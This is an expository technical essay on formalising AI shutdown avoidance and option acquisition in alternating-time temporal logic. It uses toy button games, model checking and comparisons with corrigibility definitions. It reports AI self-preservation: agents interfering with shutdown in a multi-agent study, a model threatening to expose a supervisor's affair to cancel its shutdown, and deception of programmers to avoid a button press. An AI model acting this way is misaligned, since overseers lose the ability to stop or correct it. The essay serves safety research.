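# Shutdown avoidance and option acquisition as ability formulas in alternating-time temporal logic

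## What is an ability formula, and what would it have to say about power-seeking?

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for stating what an agent, or a group of agents acting together, can force to happen whatever everyone else does. Engineers face such questions when a system has to work alongside parts they do not control. For example, they may need to know whether the controller of a level crossing can keep a train out, or whether one processor can always access a shared memory cell even if the others do not cooperate. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) gave the logic the form that later work builds on and presented an algorithm that checks its formulas against a finite model of a system.

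An ability formula is a claim that certain agents have a strategy that makes something true, whatever the others do. The question is whether "this system could stop us from switching it off" can be written as such a formula, precisely enough for a computer to check.

On September 18, 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to advance an emergency "kill switch" for the most capable AI models. According to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, the order also asks for continuing independent verification that the switch works. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, argues that, unlike ordinary engineered systems, an AI system can model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. If so, an inspector has to consider what the system can do as well as how the switch might fail by itself.

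Financial Express reports that Amelie Knecht and colleagues tested 17 AI models and found that one agent interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. Those rates describe what the models did in the situations the researchers set up. An ability formula describes what a system could do in a given formal model of its situation, considering every strategy available to it, but not how often it would do so.

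### The informal idea of power-seeking

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so it assigns very low value to any action that lets someone turn it off. Omohundro therefore expects it to resist, and also to seek more space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal.

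*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge, and people do not normally feel an urge to fill out a tax return even though most have good reason to do it.

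Avoiding shutdown and gaining options are two forms of power-seeking that a formula might express. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) treats avoiding shutdown as a special case of self-preservation. Gaining options generalizes acquiring resources, which matter in Bostrom's argument because of what an agent can do with them. Options also figure in the best-known mathematical treatment, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose numerical measure POWER averages over many possible goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes power in their model as the ability to achieve valuable future states. The two forms overlap. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that under nearly every definition a power-seeking AI avoids shutdown, because it has no power if it cannot act.

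Thorstad also splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims that are often made together: that certain things would help with many goals, and that many agents would pursue those things. An ability formula covers only the more basic question of whether the agent has any way to get them.

A formula for shutdown avoidance has to represent the AI's choices, the human's choices and a stretch of time, and it has to treat the two sides differently. It should be true only if the machine can stay on even when its operators try to stop it. The condition "there is some course of events in which the system stays on" is far too weak, since it holds of any machine whose operators could leave it running. A formula for option acquisition has to compare what the agent can force after a move with what it could force before. Both formulas need an exact account of "can force", which ATL supplies.

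### Game structures and strategies

An ATL formula is true or false at a state of a *concurrent game structure*. In the definition that Alur and colleagues give, such a structure consists of:

- a finite set of agents;
- a finite set of states, with a list of the basic propositions that are true in each;
- for each agent in each state, a set of one or more available actions;
- a rule that gives exactly one next state for each combination of actions.

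In every round, all the agents choose actions simultaneously, and the combination of their actions determines the next state. A *play* is an infinite sequence of states in which each state follows from the previous one by some combination of actions. The model has no randomness, and the agents always know the current state.

A *strategy* for an agent is a function that maps each finite sequence of states to one of the actions available to the agent in the last state of the sequence. The agent's action can therefore depend on the whole past, but not on what the other agents are choosing in the same round.

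Now take a group of agents A and give each of them a strategy. From a state q, some plays remain possible and others do not. The ones that remain are those in which the members of A act as their strategies prescribe and everybody else does anything whatever. Alur and colleagues call these plays the outcomes of the strategies from q, and they define truth by means of them:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X p is true at q when the agents in A have strategies such that p is true at the next state of every outcome from q.
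- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p is true at q when they have strategies such that every outcome from q reaches a p-state at some time, now or later.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p is true at q when they have strategies such that p is true at every state of every outcome from q, the present one included.

The 2002 paper uses geometric symbols for the three temporal operators. Later work, such as *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023), often uses the letters X, F and G. ATL has one more operator, "until", and F p is short for "true until p".

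The meaning depends mostly on the order of the quantifiers. A must choose its strategies first, and those strategies must succeed against every behaviour of the other agents. Reversing the order gives a much weaker claim, that for every behaviour of the others A has some strategy that succeeds. Rock-paper-scissors, which Laroussinie uses to explain simultaneous moves in a 2010 survey of temporal logics for games, shows the difference. Each move by the opponent has a winning reply, but no move wins against all three. So ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X win₁, the claim that player 1 can force a win in the next step, is false.

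The opponent cannot guarantee that player 1 won't win either, because each of the opponent's moves loses to one of player 1's. In games with simultaneous moves, if an agent cannot force an outcome, it does not follow that the others can prevent it. Alur and colleagues note that it does follow in turn-based games, where only one agent has a real choice in each state.

Suppose the only agents are an AI a and a human h. The formula ⟨⟨a,h⟩⟩F p gives both of them strategies. Their choices together determine each next state, so a pair of strategies produces exactly one outcome, and the formula is true exactly when some play reaches p. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G p gives nobody a strategy, so every play is an outcome, and the formula is true exactly when p holds throughout every play. Older temporal logics could already express these two extremes. ATL adds the cases in between, where some agents follow strategies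 and the rest may do anything. Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference with the shared memory cell. They call it "collaborative possibility" when all processors together can arrange for one of them to read the cell, and "adversarial possibility" when that processor can secure its own access whatever the others do.

Formulas can also sit inside one another. In the railway example of Alur and colleagues, a train asks to enter a crossing and a controller, written ctr, grants, delays or denies the request. One of the properties they state is

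⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ((out_of_gate ∧ ¬grant) → ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩G out_of_gate).

Whenever the train is outside without permission, in any play, the controller has a strategy that keeps it outside forever. An operator of an AI system would like the same kind of guarantee about a stop button.

### The button model

The smallest model in which an AI agent and a human can compete over a shutdown button has three states. This model is an illustration and does not come from the works named above. In *on*, the AI system is running and the button works. In *dead*, the system is running but the button no longer works. In *off*, the human has permanently shut the system down. Each name is also a proposition that is true only in that state.

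In *on*, the AI (agent a) chooses between work and disable, while the human (agent h) chooses between wait and press. In *dead* and *off*, each agent has only an idle action, so the play stays there permanently. The outcome is unclear only when the AI disables the button in the same round that the human presses it, and versions A and B of the model have opposite outcomes for this case.

| a chooses | h chooses | next state, version A | next state, version B |
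|---|---|---|---|
| work | wait | on | on |
| work | press | off | off |
| disable | wait | dead | dead |
| disable | press | **off** | **dead** |

In version A the stop signal takes effect before the sabotage does. In version B the sabotage comes first.

Can the AI force the button to be dead sooner or later? The formula is ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F dead, evaluated at *on*.

In version A, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F dead is false at *on*. Any strategy for a prescribes either work or disable in the first round, and if h presses in that round, the next state is *off* in both cases. The play then stays at *off* forever and never reaches *dead*. Since this play is a possible outcome of every strategy for a, no strategy guarantees that the play reaches *dead*.

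In version B, let a's strategy be to disable the button in the first round. Every outcome then reaches *dead* after one step, whether h waits or presses, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F dead is true at *on*.

One entry in the table therefore determines the result, and the right entry for a real machine can't be found by logic. It depends on how quickly the stop signal travels and whether the system can affect the process that carries it out. If a checker reports "false" for version A, that result applies to the machine only to the extent that version A describes it accurately.

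The "false" result in version A is also less reassuring than it may look. The two agents can together reach *dead* if the AI disables and the human waits, so ⟨⟨a,h⟩⟩F dead is true. The human can rule this out only by pressing in the first round, which makes ⟨⟨h⟩⟩G ¬dead true at *on* but also means the machine does no work after that round. If the human waits even once, the AI can succeed by disabling in that round. The phrase "whatever the others do" includes an immediate press by the human, however unlikely that is in practice.

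Version A also shows that an agent can be able to force "one or the other" without being able to force either. If a disables the button in *on*, the next state is either *dead* or *off*, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X (dead ∨ off) is true, and the AI can force the system to leave *on*. Yet ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X dead is false, because h may press, and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X off is false, because h may wait. Laroussinie lists this among the ways in which strategy quantifiers differ from a plain "there is a play". Any list of an agent's options therefore has to distinguish the power to leave a state from the power to choose the next one.

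### How a model checker finds the answer

The model-checking algorithm of Alur and colleagues works backwards from the target, so it doesn't need to go through strategies one by one, which would be infeasible in a larger model. Its basic operation, Pre, takes a set of states Z and returns every state in which the agent has an action that puts the next state in Z whatever the others choose. To evaluate ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p, the checker starts with the states where p is true, adds all the states that Pre returns for this set, and repeats this step with the enlarged set until no new states appear. The formula is true in exactly the states collected. Laroussinie describes the result as a least fixed point, the smallest set that contains the p-states and that this step cannot enlarge.

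For ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F dead, the procedure starts with the set {dead}. In version A, *on* is not in Pre({dead}). If a chooses work, neither of h's replies leads to *dead*, and if a chooses disable, h can reply with press, which leads to *off*. Since *off* leads only to itself, the procedure stops at {dead}, and the formula is false at *on*. In version B, disable leads to *dead* against both replies, so the procedure adds *on* to the set. The next round does not add *off*, and the procedure stops at {dead, on}.

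The purpose of the rounds is clearer in a slightly longer model, where sabotage takes two steps. From *on*, disable leads to *loose* if the human waits and to *off* if the human presses the button. From *loose*, disable leads to *dead* whatever the human does. The first round adds *loose* to {dead}. The second round does not add *on*, because pressing the button there still leads to *off*. Once the system enters the final set, {dead, loose}, the human can no longer be sure of stopping the sabotage, so *on* is the last state in which pressing the button is certain to help.

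The procedure is right about the states it adds, because from each one the agent has an action that leads, against every reply, to a state that joined in an earlier round. If the agent keeps choosing such actions, the play reaches a p-state in at most as many steps as there were rounds. This strategy depends only on the present state, which is why, as Alur and colleagues remark, ATL's truth conditions stay the same on finite structures if strategies have no memory of the past.

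Now consider a state that is still outside the set when the procedure stops. The procedure did not add it, so for each action the agent can take there, the opponents have at least one reply that leads to a state outside the set. Every strategy of the agent therefore has an outcome that stays outside the set forever and never reaches a state satisfying p. The reply may depend on the agent's action, so this argument does not show that the opponents have a strategy of their own for avoiding p. As in rock-paper-scissors, neither side may be able to guarantee its goal.

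For ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G p, the checker uses the opposite procedure. It starts with all the states where p is true and discards any state from which the agent cannot force the next step to stay within the remaining set. It repeats this until there is nothing left to discard. When formulas are nested, the checker evaluates the innermost first and treats each result as a new proposition.

Checking a formula is fast relative to the size of the model. Alur and colleagues prove that it takes time proportional to the number of transitions multiplied by the length of the formula. A transition is one combination of actions in one state, so the button model has six transitions, four in *on* and one in each of the permanent states.

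Realistic models are hard to check because of their size. Alur and colleagues warn that the number of states typically grows exponentially with the size of the system's description. Thirty yes-or-no variables, for example, allow more than a billion states. Laroussinie adds that the transition table may grow exponentially with the number of agents. Symbolic checkers such as MOCHA, which Alur and colleagues mention, reduce the work by representing sets of states as Boolean expressions instead of listing each state. Even so, checking any large AI system would require a simplified model of the system and its surroundings, and somebody would have to decide what to leave out.

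## How can shutdown avoidance be written as an ability formula?

At least three ATL formulas could express the claim that an AI system can avoid shutdown. The formulas and the proofs that relate them are constructed from the semantics of Alur and colleagues. As before, a is the AI agent, h is the human, and *off* is the state in which the system has permanently shut down.

- ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬off, the *stay-on formula*, is true when the AI has a strategy that keeps it running forever, whatever the human does.
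- ¬⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off, the *no-sure-stop formula*, is true when the human has no strategy that is certain to switch the AI off.
- ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F ¬⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off, the *escape formula*, is true when the AI has a strategy that is certain to reach, now or later, a state in which the human has no sure way to switch it off.

The stay-on formula describes an ability the AI has, while the no-sure-stop formula describes only an ability the human lacks. The escape formula seems closest to the everyday idea of a machine that disables its own off switch, because it describes the AI's actions leading to the loss of human control.

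In version A of the button model, where the stop signal takes effect before the sabotage, all three formulas are false at *on*. An immediate press leads to *off* whatever the AI does, so the human has a sure way to switch the AI off, and no AI strategy guarantees staying on. For the escape formula, a checker first finds the states in which the human has no sure way to switch the AI off. The only one is *dead*, where the human can only idle. The AI cannot force the play into *dead*, so the escape formula is false.

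In version B the sabotage takes effect first, and all three formulas are true at *on*. The AI can force the play into *dead*, from which it never reaches *off*. The human has no strategy that guarantees reaching *off*, since the AI may disable the button at the moment of the press. The escape formula is true immediately, because F includes the present state and the human already has no such strategy at *on*.

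The formulas also agree in the other two states: all three are true in *dead* and false in *off*. They differ only in other models.

### Which formula implies which

The stay-on formula implies the no-sure-stop formula. Suppose the AI has a strategy that keeps every outcome away from *off*, and the human has a strategy that makes every outcome reach *off*. If both followed their strategies, the single resulting play would have to reach *off* and also never reach it, which is impossible. So if the AI has such a strategy, the human does not.

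The no-sure-stop formula implies the escape formula because F covers the present. If the human already has no sure way to stop the AI, as when the builders forgot to install a stop button, the escape formula is true without any action by the AI.

An obvious repair is to require that the human does have a sure way at the start:

⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F ¬⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off.

But if *off* is permanent, no state of any model satisfies this formula. Suppose the human has a sure way now and follows it. At every state along the play before *off*, the rest of the strategy still guarantees reaching *off*. Once the play reaches *off*, it stays there, so F off is true. The human therefore always keeps a sure way, and the AI has no strategy that guarantees reaching a state without one. So whenever shutdown is permanent, the escape formula and the no-sure-stop formula are true in exactly the same states, even if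 the agents move simultaneously.

The no-sure-stop and escape formulas can differ in truth value when *off* is not permanent. Suppose a scheduled power cut will switch the machine off whatever anyone does, and the machine will then restart with its button disabled and no further cuts to come. The play is certain to reach *off* once, so the no-sure-stop formula is false at the start. The escape formula is true because the play is also certain to reach a state in which nobody can stop the machine.

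So an AI cannot force a permanent shutdown power away from a human who is determined to keep it. In version A, however, a human who waits even once may lose it. The formula ⟨⟨a,h⟩⟩F ¬⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off expresses this danger and is true at *on* in version A. This danger is the more realistic one for an operator who wants the machine to do some work, and none of the three candidates covers it.

### A game in which neither side has a sure way

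The no-sure-stop formula does not imply the stay-on formula. Suppose an AI system can run on either of two machines. In each round, the AI picks one machine while the human cuts the power to one. If the human cuts the power to the machine the AI picked, the AI is permanently off. Otherwise, the power comes back and the AI and the human choose again.

| | h cuts machine 1 | h cuts machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
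| a runs on machine 1 | off | on |
| a runs on machine 2 | on | off |

The stay-on formula is false at *on*. Any strategy for the AI fixes its first pick, say machine 1, and in one outcome of that strategy, the human cuts machine 1 in the first round.

The no-sure-stop formula is nevertheless true. A strategy guarantees *off* only if all of its outcomes reach *off*, and every human strategy has an outcome in which the AI picks the other machine in every round, so that *off* is never reached. The AI does not have to know where the cut will come, because picking correctly by luck in every round is a possible outcome. Repeating the game therefore does not help the human when strategies fix every choice, as they do in ATL. Allowing random choices would change the result.

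In the introduction to their paper, Alur and colleagues explain a formula which means that a component cannot violate a condition on its own, and they infer that the other components can cooperate to maintain it. That inference is correct when agents take turns, but it fails in the matching game, where the human has no strategy that is sure to violate "the AI stays on" and the AI has no strategy that maintains it.

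An operator who wants assurance that a shutdown button works needs a checker to show that the no-sure-stop formula is false, because that means the human has a strategy that is sure to stop the AI. Showing that the stay-on formula is false establishes only that the AI cannot guarantee it will stay on.

### When the gap closes

Game theorists study this gap under the name determinacy. Avni and Murra (2026), in *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity*, call a game determined if, for every starting state and every division of the players into two coalitions, either one coalition can guarantee its objective or the other can guarantee that the objective fails. If the shutdown game is determined, either the AI has a strategy for staying on or the human has one for reaching *off*. The no-sure-stop formula then implies the stay-on formula, and the two are equivalent.

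Avni and Murra cite the classical result that turn-based games with full information are determined. The proof for shutdown is short. A state is a *refuge* if the human has no sure way to reach *off* from it.

- If it is the AI's turn in a refuge, at least one of its moves leads to another refuge. Otherwise every move would lead to a state from which the human can force *off*, and the human would have had a sure way already.
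- If it is the human's turn in a refuge, every move leads to another refuge. Otherwise the human could take the exception and force *off* from there.

The AI can therefore keep the play inside the refuges forever, and *off* is not a refuge. So if players take turns and shutdown is permanent, all three formulas are true in the same states.

Simultaneous moves can break this argument, because in a refuge, as in rock-paper-scissors, the AI may have no single action that works against everything the human could do. Avni and Murra turn a simultaneous game into two turn-based games, in each of which one coalition has to reveal its move before the other chooses, in every round. A coalition has a winning strategy in the original game exactly when it wins the version in which it reveals its own moves first. In the matching game, whoever reveals first loses, because the human can cut whichever machine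 the AI announces, and the AI can run on the other machine if the human announces the cut. An ability formula therefore measures what an agent could do if its opponent always knew its next move. The stay-on formula understates the practical power to avoid shutdown of an AI whose choices nobody can foresee.

Some simultaneous games are still determined, and a test on single rounds can show it. *From local to global determinacy in concurrent graph games* is about the conditions under which determinacy carries over from single interactions to the whole game. A round can be written as a table of next states, with the AI's actions as rows and the human's as columns. The round is determined if every way of marking each possible next state as a win for the AI or the human produces a full row of wins for the AI or a full column of wins for the human. If every round is determined, the proof about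 refuges works again. In a refuge, no column leads entirely outside the refuges, so some row stays entirely inside them, and the AI can choose that row.

Both versions of the button model pass this test. In version A, the column for *press* contains only *off*. If *off* is a win for the human, that column is full. If *off* is a win for the AI, a row is full when *on* or *dead* is also a win for the AI, and the column for *wait* is full when neither is. The matching game fails because every row and column is mixed when *off* is a win for the human and *on* is a win for the AI. *From local to global determinacy in concurrent graph games* (2021) gives the same pattern, under its usual name of matching pennies, as an interaction in which neither player has a winning strategy.

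Avni and Murra find something similar in bidding games, where the players bid simultaneously in each round for the right to make the next move. They prove that these games are determined if fixed rankings of the players settle ties and the rounding of payments. Under a less orderly rule for ties, they find a four-player game in which neither of two coalitions can guarantee a win. Versions A and B of the button model resemble fixed rules for a tie between the press and the sabotage. A fixed priority ensures that one side can guarantee its outcome, but the designers still have to give the priority to the stop signal.

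### Inability as a subject of its own

The no-sure-stop formula is the negation of an ability, and Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, studies such negations systematically. Wang works in Coalition Logic, which covers only the next step, so ⟨C⟩φ means the same as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ in ATL. Wang adds an operator Iab, for inability, and defines Iab_C φ as ¬⟨C⟩φ. Wang proves that the operator adds no expressive power, but it makes it easier to see which inferences about limits are sound. The shutdown examples in this table illustrate Wang's laws.

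| Proposed law | Valid? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| If a group is unable to ensure φ, so is every part of it. | yes | If two AI systems together cannot disable a button, neither can do it alone. |
| If two agents are each unable to ensure φ, so is the pair. | no | Each of two AI systems holds one of the two keys that disable a button. |
| If a group is unable to ensure a weaker goal, it is unable to ensure a stronger one. | yes | A system that cannot ensure that at least one of two buttons fails cannot ensure that both fail. |
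| If a group can ensure neither φ nor ψ, it cannot ensure "φ or ψ". | no | In version A the AI can force "*dead* or *off*" but neither one by itself. |
| If a group is unable to ensure φ, the remaining agents can ensure ¬φ. | no | In the matching game, neither side can ensure its preferred next state. |
| All agents together are unable to ensure φ exactly when φ is false in every possible next state. | yes | If the AI and the human cannot reach *dead* together, no combination of their actions leads there. |

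Wang's counterexample for pairs has two agents with two actions each, and φ results only if both choose the first action. Either agent can prevent φ, so neither can ensure it alone, but together they can. An inspector who checks several AI systems one at a time, and finds that none can disable a button, therefore still doesn't know whether they could disable it together.

Wang's counterexample to the law about remaining agents is a single round of matching pennies. The logic has no temporal operators F or G, and the paper leaves inability over time to future work. The repeated matching game shows that this particular failure persists when the agents have unlimited rounds.

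Wang suggests applying the operator to harm, to express that a system cannot guarantee a harmful outcome. Wang warns that this would not fully guarantee safety, since harm may still occur under some combinations of actions. The paper's claim that this statement is stronger than saying that no harm is occurring now does not fit its definitions. A proposition can be true now even if an agent cannot ensure it at the next step, so neither statement implies the other.

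### Ability and conduct in published requirements

Most published requirements for shutdown are not about ability. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and list four conditions. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proposed three conditions for the narrower problem of shutdown, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares them with the earlier four. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define *shutdown instructability* by three clauses about a particular agent's policy, the rule by which it actually chooses its actions. Current guidance for developers of AI agents also includes a principle of interruptibility, under which operators can stop an agent at any point and the agent cannot tamper with the means of stopping it.

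| Source | Requirement | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | Tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter the system or turn it off | the AI's conduct |
| Soares and colleagues | Do not attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers | the AI's conduct |
| Soares and colleagues | Tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them | the AI's conduct |
| Soares and colleagues | Preserve the programmers' ability to correct the system or shut it down | conduct that protects an ability |
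| Thornley | Shut down when someone presses the button | the AI's conduct |
| Thornley | Do not try to prevent or cause the press | the AI's conduct |
| Thornley | Otherwise pursue goals competently | the AI's conduct |
| Carey and Everitt | Obedience: a request for shutdown always leads to shutdown | the AI's conduct |
| Carey and Everitt | Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse | the human's conduct, under the AI's influence |
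| Carey and Everitt | Caution: shutdown has no negative expected value for the human | consequences of the AI's conduct |
| Interruptibility | Operators can stop the agent at any point | the human's ability |
| Interruptibility | The agent cannot tamper with the means of stopping it | the AI's inability |

Interruptibility is the easiest of these to write in ATL. If "stop" means shutdown in the next step, its first clause becomes

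⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G (¬off → ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X off).

Interruptibility requires that in every play, at every state where the system is still running, the human can switch it off in one step. Version B fails this test at *on*. Version A fails it too, because a play can reach *dead*, even though all three formulas for shutdown avoidance are false at *on* in that version. Ruling out those three formulas therefore does not establish interruptibility. The clause about tampering also has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker, ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F dead, means that the AI cannot guarantee that the button is eventually disabled, and it is true in version A. The stronger, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬dead, means that no course of events leads to a disabled button, and it is false in version A. Since the principle applies at any point, including after the human has waited for a while, the stronger formula fits it better.

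The fourth condition of Soares and colleagues requires the AI to preserve the human's ability to switch it off, but an ATL formula can only state that the AI is able to do so. In version A the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off is true at *on*, because an AI that always works preserves the human's sure way to switch it off. An AI that disables the button while the human waits destroys it. In version B the formula is false because the button's design gives the human no sure way for the AI to preserve.

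In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi turns this condition into a score. The button counts as functional in a state if the system shuts down when the AI waits and the human replies "off". The AI loses points if its action changes the probability that the button is functional, compared with doing nothing. This test of whether the button is functional assumes the AI waits, so it is weaker than ⟨⟨h⟩⟩X off, which must hold whatever the AI does. If the AI's ordinary work counts as waiting, the button in version B is functional at *on*, even though the AI could defeat it in the same round.

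Obedience in Carey and Everitt's sense also depends on what the AI actually does, so whether an AI is obedient and whether the avoidance formulas are true are separate questions. Carey and Everitt imagine setting the human's request to "shut down", whatever the human would otherwise have decided, and require that the AI and any subagents then shut down with probability 1. An AI in version B that always works meets this requirement because every press leads to *off*, although all three avoidance formulas are true of it. An AI in version A that disables the button in the first round violates the requirement for any later request, although all three formulas are false at *on*.

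The remaining two clauses, vigilance and caution, cover cases that obedience does not. Vigilance requires the human to request shutdown whenever, given the human's information, it has a higher expected value than letting the AI continue. Caution requires shutdown to have a non-negative expected value for the human, which addresses the case where an AI makes itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would not ask it to stop. Carey and Everitt prove that the three clauses together give the human a non-negative expected value. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient AI complies, so the human does at least as well as under shutdown, which caution ensures is no worse than zero. The three formulas contain no values or probabilities, so they have no counterpart to vigilance, caution or this result.

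Thornley's ban on causing the press has no counterpart in them either. The relevant ability would be ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F off, which is false at *on* in both versions because the human may never press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops this ban because an AI whose actions would lead to catastrophe may be right to encourage a shutdown request.

Soares and colleagues would object to a purely ability-based requirement for a different reason. They think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot, because a capable system might find a way around restrictions its designers thought were solid. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Their argument is a reason not to rely on inability alone, but it doesn't count against checking for inability, particularly while nobody can confirm what a system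 wants.

### The blind spot for persuasion

Soares and colleagues list four ways a capable agent might avoid shutdown: disabling the shutdown code, physically preventing the programmers from pressing the button, building new agents without shutdown buttons, and manipulating the programmers into not pressing the button. The first two change what the human can do, so a sufficiently detailed game structure can represent them. The formula covers new agents if *off* means that the system and all its successors have stopped. Manipulation is different because the human can still press the button.

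Suppose the AI in version A can also choose *talk* in *on*, with the same effect on the next state as *work*. After enough talk the human may be very unlikely to press, but *press* remains available and still leads to *off*. Every ATL formula keeps its truth value, since truth depends only on the states, the available actions and the rule for the next state. Adding a separate state in which the human has been persuaded would not change the human's ability as long as pressing still worked there. All three avoidance formulas would remain false at *on*, even if the AI could talk any operator out of pressing.

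The formula also fails to capture threats. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a 2025 experiment in which the AI model Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The supervisor could still go ahead with the shutdown, so ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off would be true throughout.

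People can also fail to use a stop button without any interference. *The Law of Stop* recounts how an escalator at a Massachusetts transit station trapped a man by his clothing in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked stop button nearby. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Any of those riders had the ability that ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F off describes. A related problem, which concerns knowledge, is that a human may be unable to see that anything is wrong.

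To represent persuasion, a model must specify how the AI's behaviour affects the human's choice. Soares and colleagues do this by making the probability that the human presses the shutdown button depend on the agent's first action. The agent receives its normal payoff if the button isn't pressed, and a fixed payoff for shutting down if it is. For example, an honest action might have a normal payoff of 10 and leave a 50% chance of a press, while a deceptive action has a normal payoff of 9 and reduces that chance to 10%. If the payoff for shutdown is 0, the expected payoff is 5 for honesty and 8.1 for deception. Deception remains the better choice for the agent until the payoff for shutdown reaches 7.75. Soares and colleagues prove that such a threshold exists in general, and that too high a payoff for shutdown gives the agent an incentive to get the button pressed.

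Vigilance is the clause in Carey and Everitt's definition that rules out deception and threats. An AI that talks its operator out of a needed shutdown can still be obedient, because it would have complied with a request, but it has failed to ensure that the human asks when necessary. The clause does not exclude all manipulation. In their example, an AI might cure cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human could still prefer to let it run. Checking vigilance also requires knowing what is good for the human, which Carey and Everitt acknowledge makes their definition hard to use directly.

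A modeller could instead represent persuasion in ATL by removing *press* from the human's actions once the AI has been persuasive enough. The no-sure-stop formula would then be true in the persuaded state, as it is in *dead*. But the model would treat a human who will not press the same as one who cannot, and an AI that gave its operators good reasons to leave it running would count as having escaped their control.

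## How can gaining options be written as an ability formula?

A formula for avoiding shutdown only has to mention *off*, but gaining options involves many outcomes, and a modeller has to choose which ones to count. The *target family* is the finite list of chosen targets, each a goal such as F p₁, "p₁ at some time, now or later". An agent's *option set* at a state contains the targets it can force from there, so F p₁ belongs to agent a's option set when ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p₁ is true at that state. Like the shutdown formulas, these definitions and the formulas below are constructions based on the semantics of Alur and colleagues.

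Options in this sense are alternatives. A delivery robot whose battery lasts for one trip may have one strategy that forces F lab and another that forces F depot. Both targets are then in its option set, although no single strategy forces both.

### Counting options

Let t₁ stand for ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p₁, t₂ for ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p₂ and so on. With three targets, the agent can force at least two of them when this formula is true:

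(t₁ ∧ t₂) ∨ (t₁ ∧ t₃) ∨ (t₂ ∧ t₃).

In general, "at least k targets" is a disjunction with one part for each group of k targets, so the formula grows quickly. For 10 targets and k = 5, it has 252 parts with five ability formulas each, or 1,260 occurrences in total.

A checker can avoid the long version by evaluating each of the ten ability formulas once, labeling every state with the number that are true there, and treating "count ≥ 5" as a new proposition, as it does with the inner parts of any nested formula. The ten evaluations take time proportional to ten times the number of transitions, by the bound of Alur and colleagues. The same labels can be reused for every k.

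### Why an option within reach is not a new option

The obvious formula for option acquisition is

¬(count ≥ k+1) ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F (count ≥ k+1).

The *gain formula* is true when the agent can force at most k targets now but can force its way to a state from which it could force more than k.

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor outside a locked storeroom, with the key on a hook beside it and nobody able to interfere. Taking the key doesn't add F storeroom to the robot's option set, although it looks like a clear case of gaining an option. F storeroom was in the set from the beginning, because the robot could take the key, unlock the door and go in.

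The example is an instance of a general law:

⟨⟨a⟩⟩F ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p → ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p.

To prove it, suppose the left side is true at a state q. Then the agent has a strategy whose outcomes all reach some state where ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p is true. For each such state r, choose a strategy that guarantees reaching p from r. Let the agent follow the original strategy until the play first enters one of these states, then follow the strategy chosen for that state. This combination is a strategy because in ATL an action may depend on the whole sequence of states so far. Each of its outcomes reaches some r and then a state where p is true, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p is true at q.

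*Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies* describes ATL's strategies as revocable. In a nested formula, the agent can drop its earlier strategy at the inner ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ and choose again. The proof shows that for goals of the form F p this freedom gives the agent no extra ability, since it could have planned the change from the start.

It follows that any outcome the agent could force from a state it can force its way to was already in its option set. If the agent can force the play into one particular state r, then every target of the form F p that it can force from r is one it can force now. The option set may shrink on the way to r, but it cannot grow. This fits badly with the informal idea of power-seeking, in which acquiring money or computing power is a leading example. An agent that can be sure of getting the money already has, in ATL's sense, every eventual outcome that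 the money would let it force. (Turner and colleagues' measure POWER has a similar limit when the agent barely discounts the future.)

### Where a gain is possible

The proof uses only one property of the goal: if the rest of a play from some point on achieves the goal, so does the whole play. F p and "p again and again, forever" both have this property. An agent can gain the ability to achieve goals that lack it.

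A target with a deadline is the most natural case. Let the target be X storeroom, meaning "in the storeroom at the next step". The robot in the corridor cannot force this, because it needs one step for the key and another for the door, but it can once it holds the key. It has gained only time, since an agent that can force its way to r in one step, and can force p from r within k steps, can already force p within k+1 steps.

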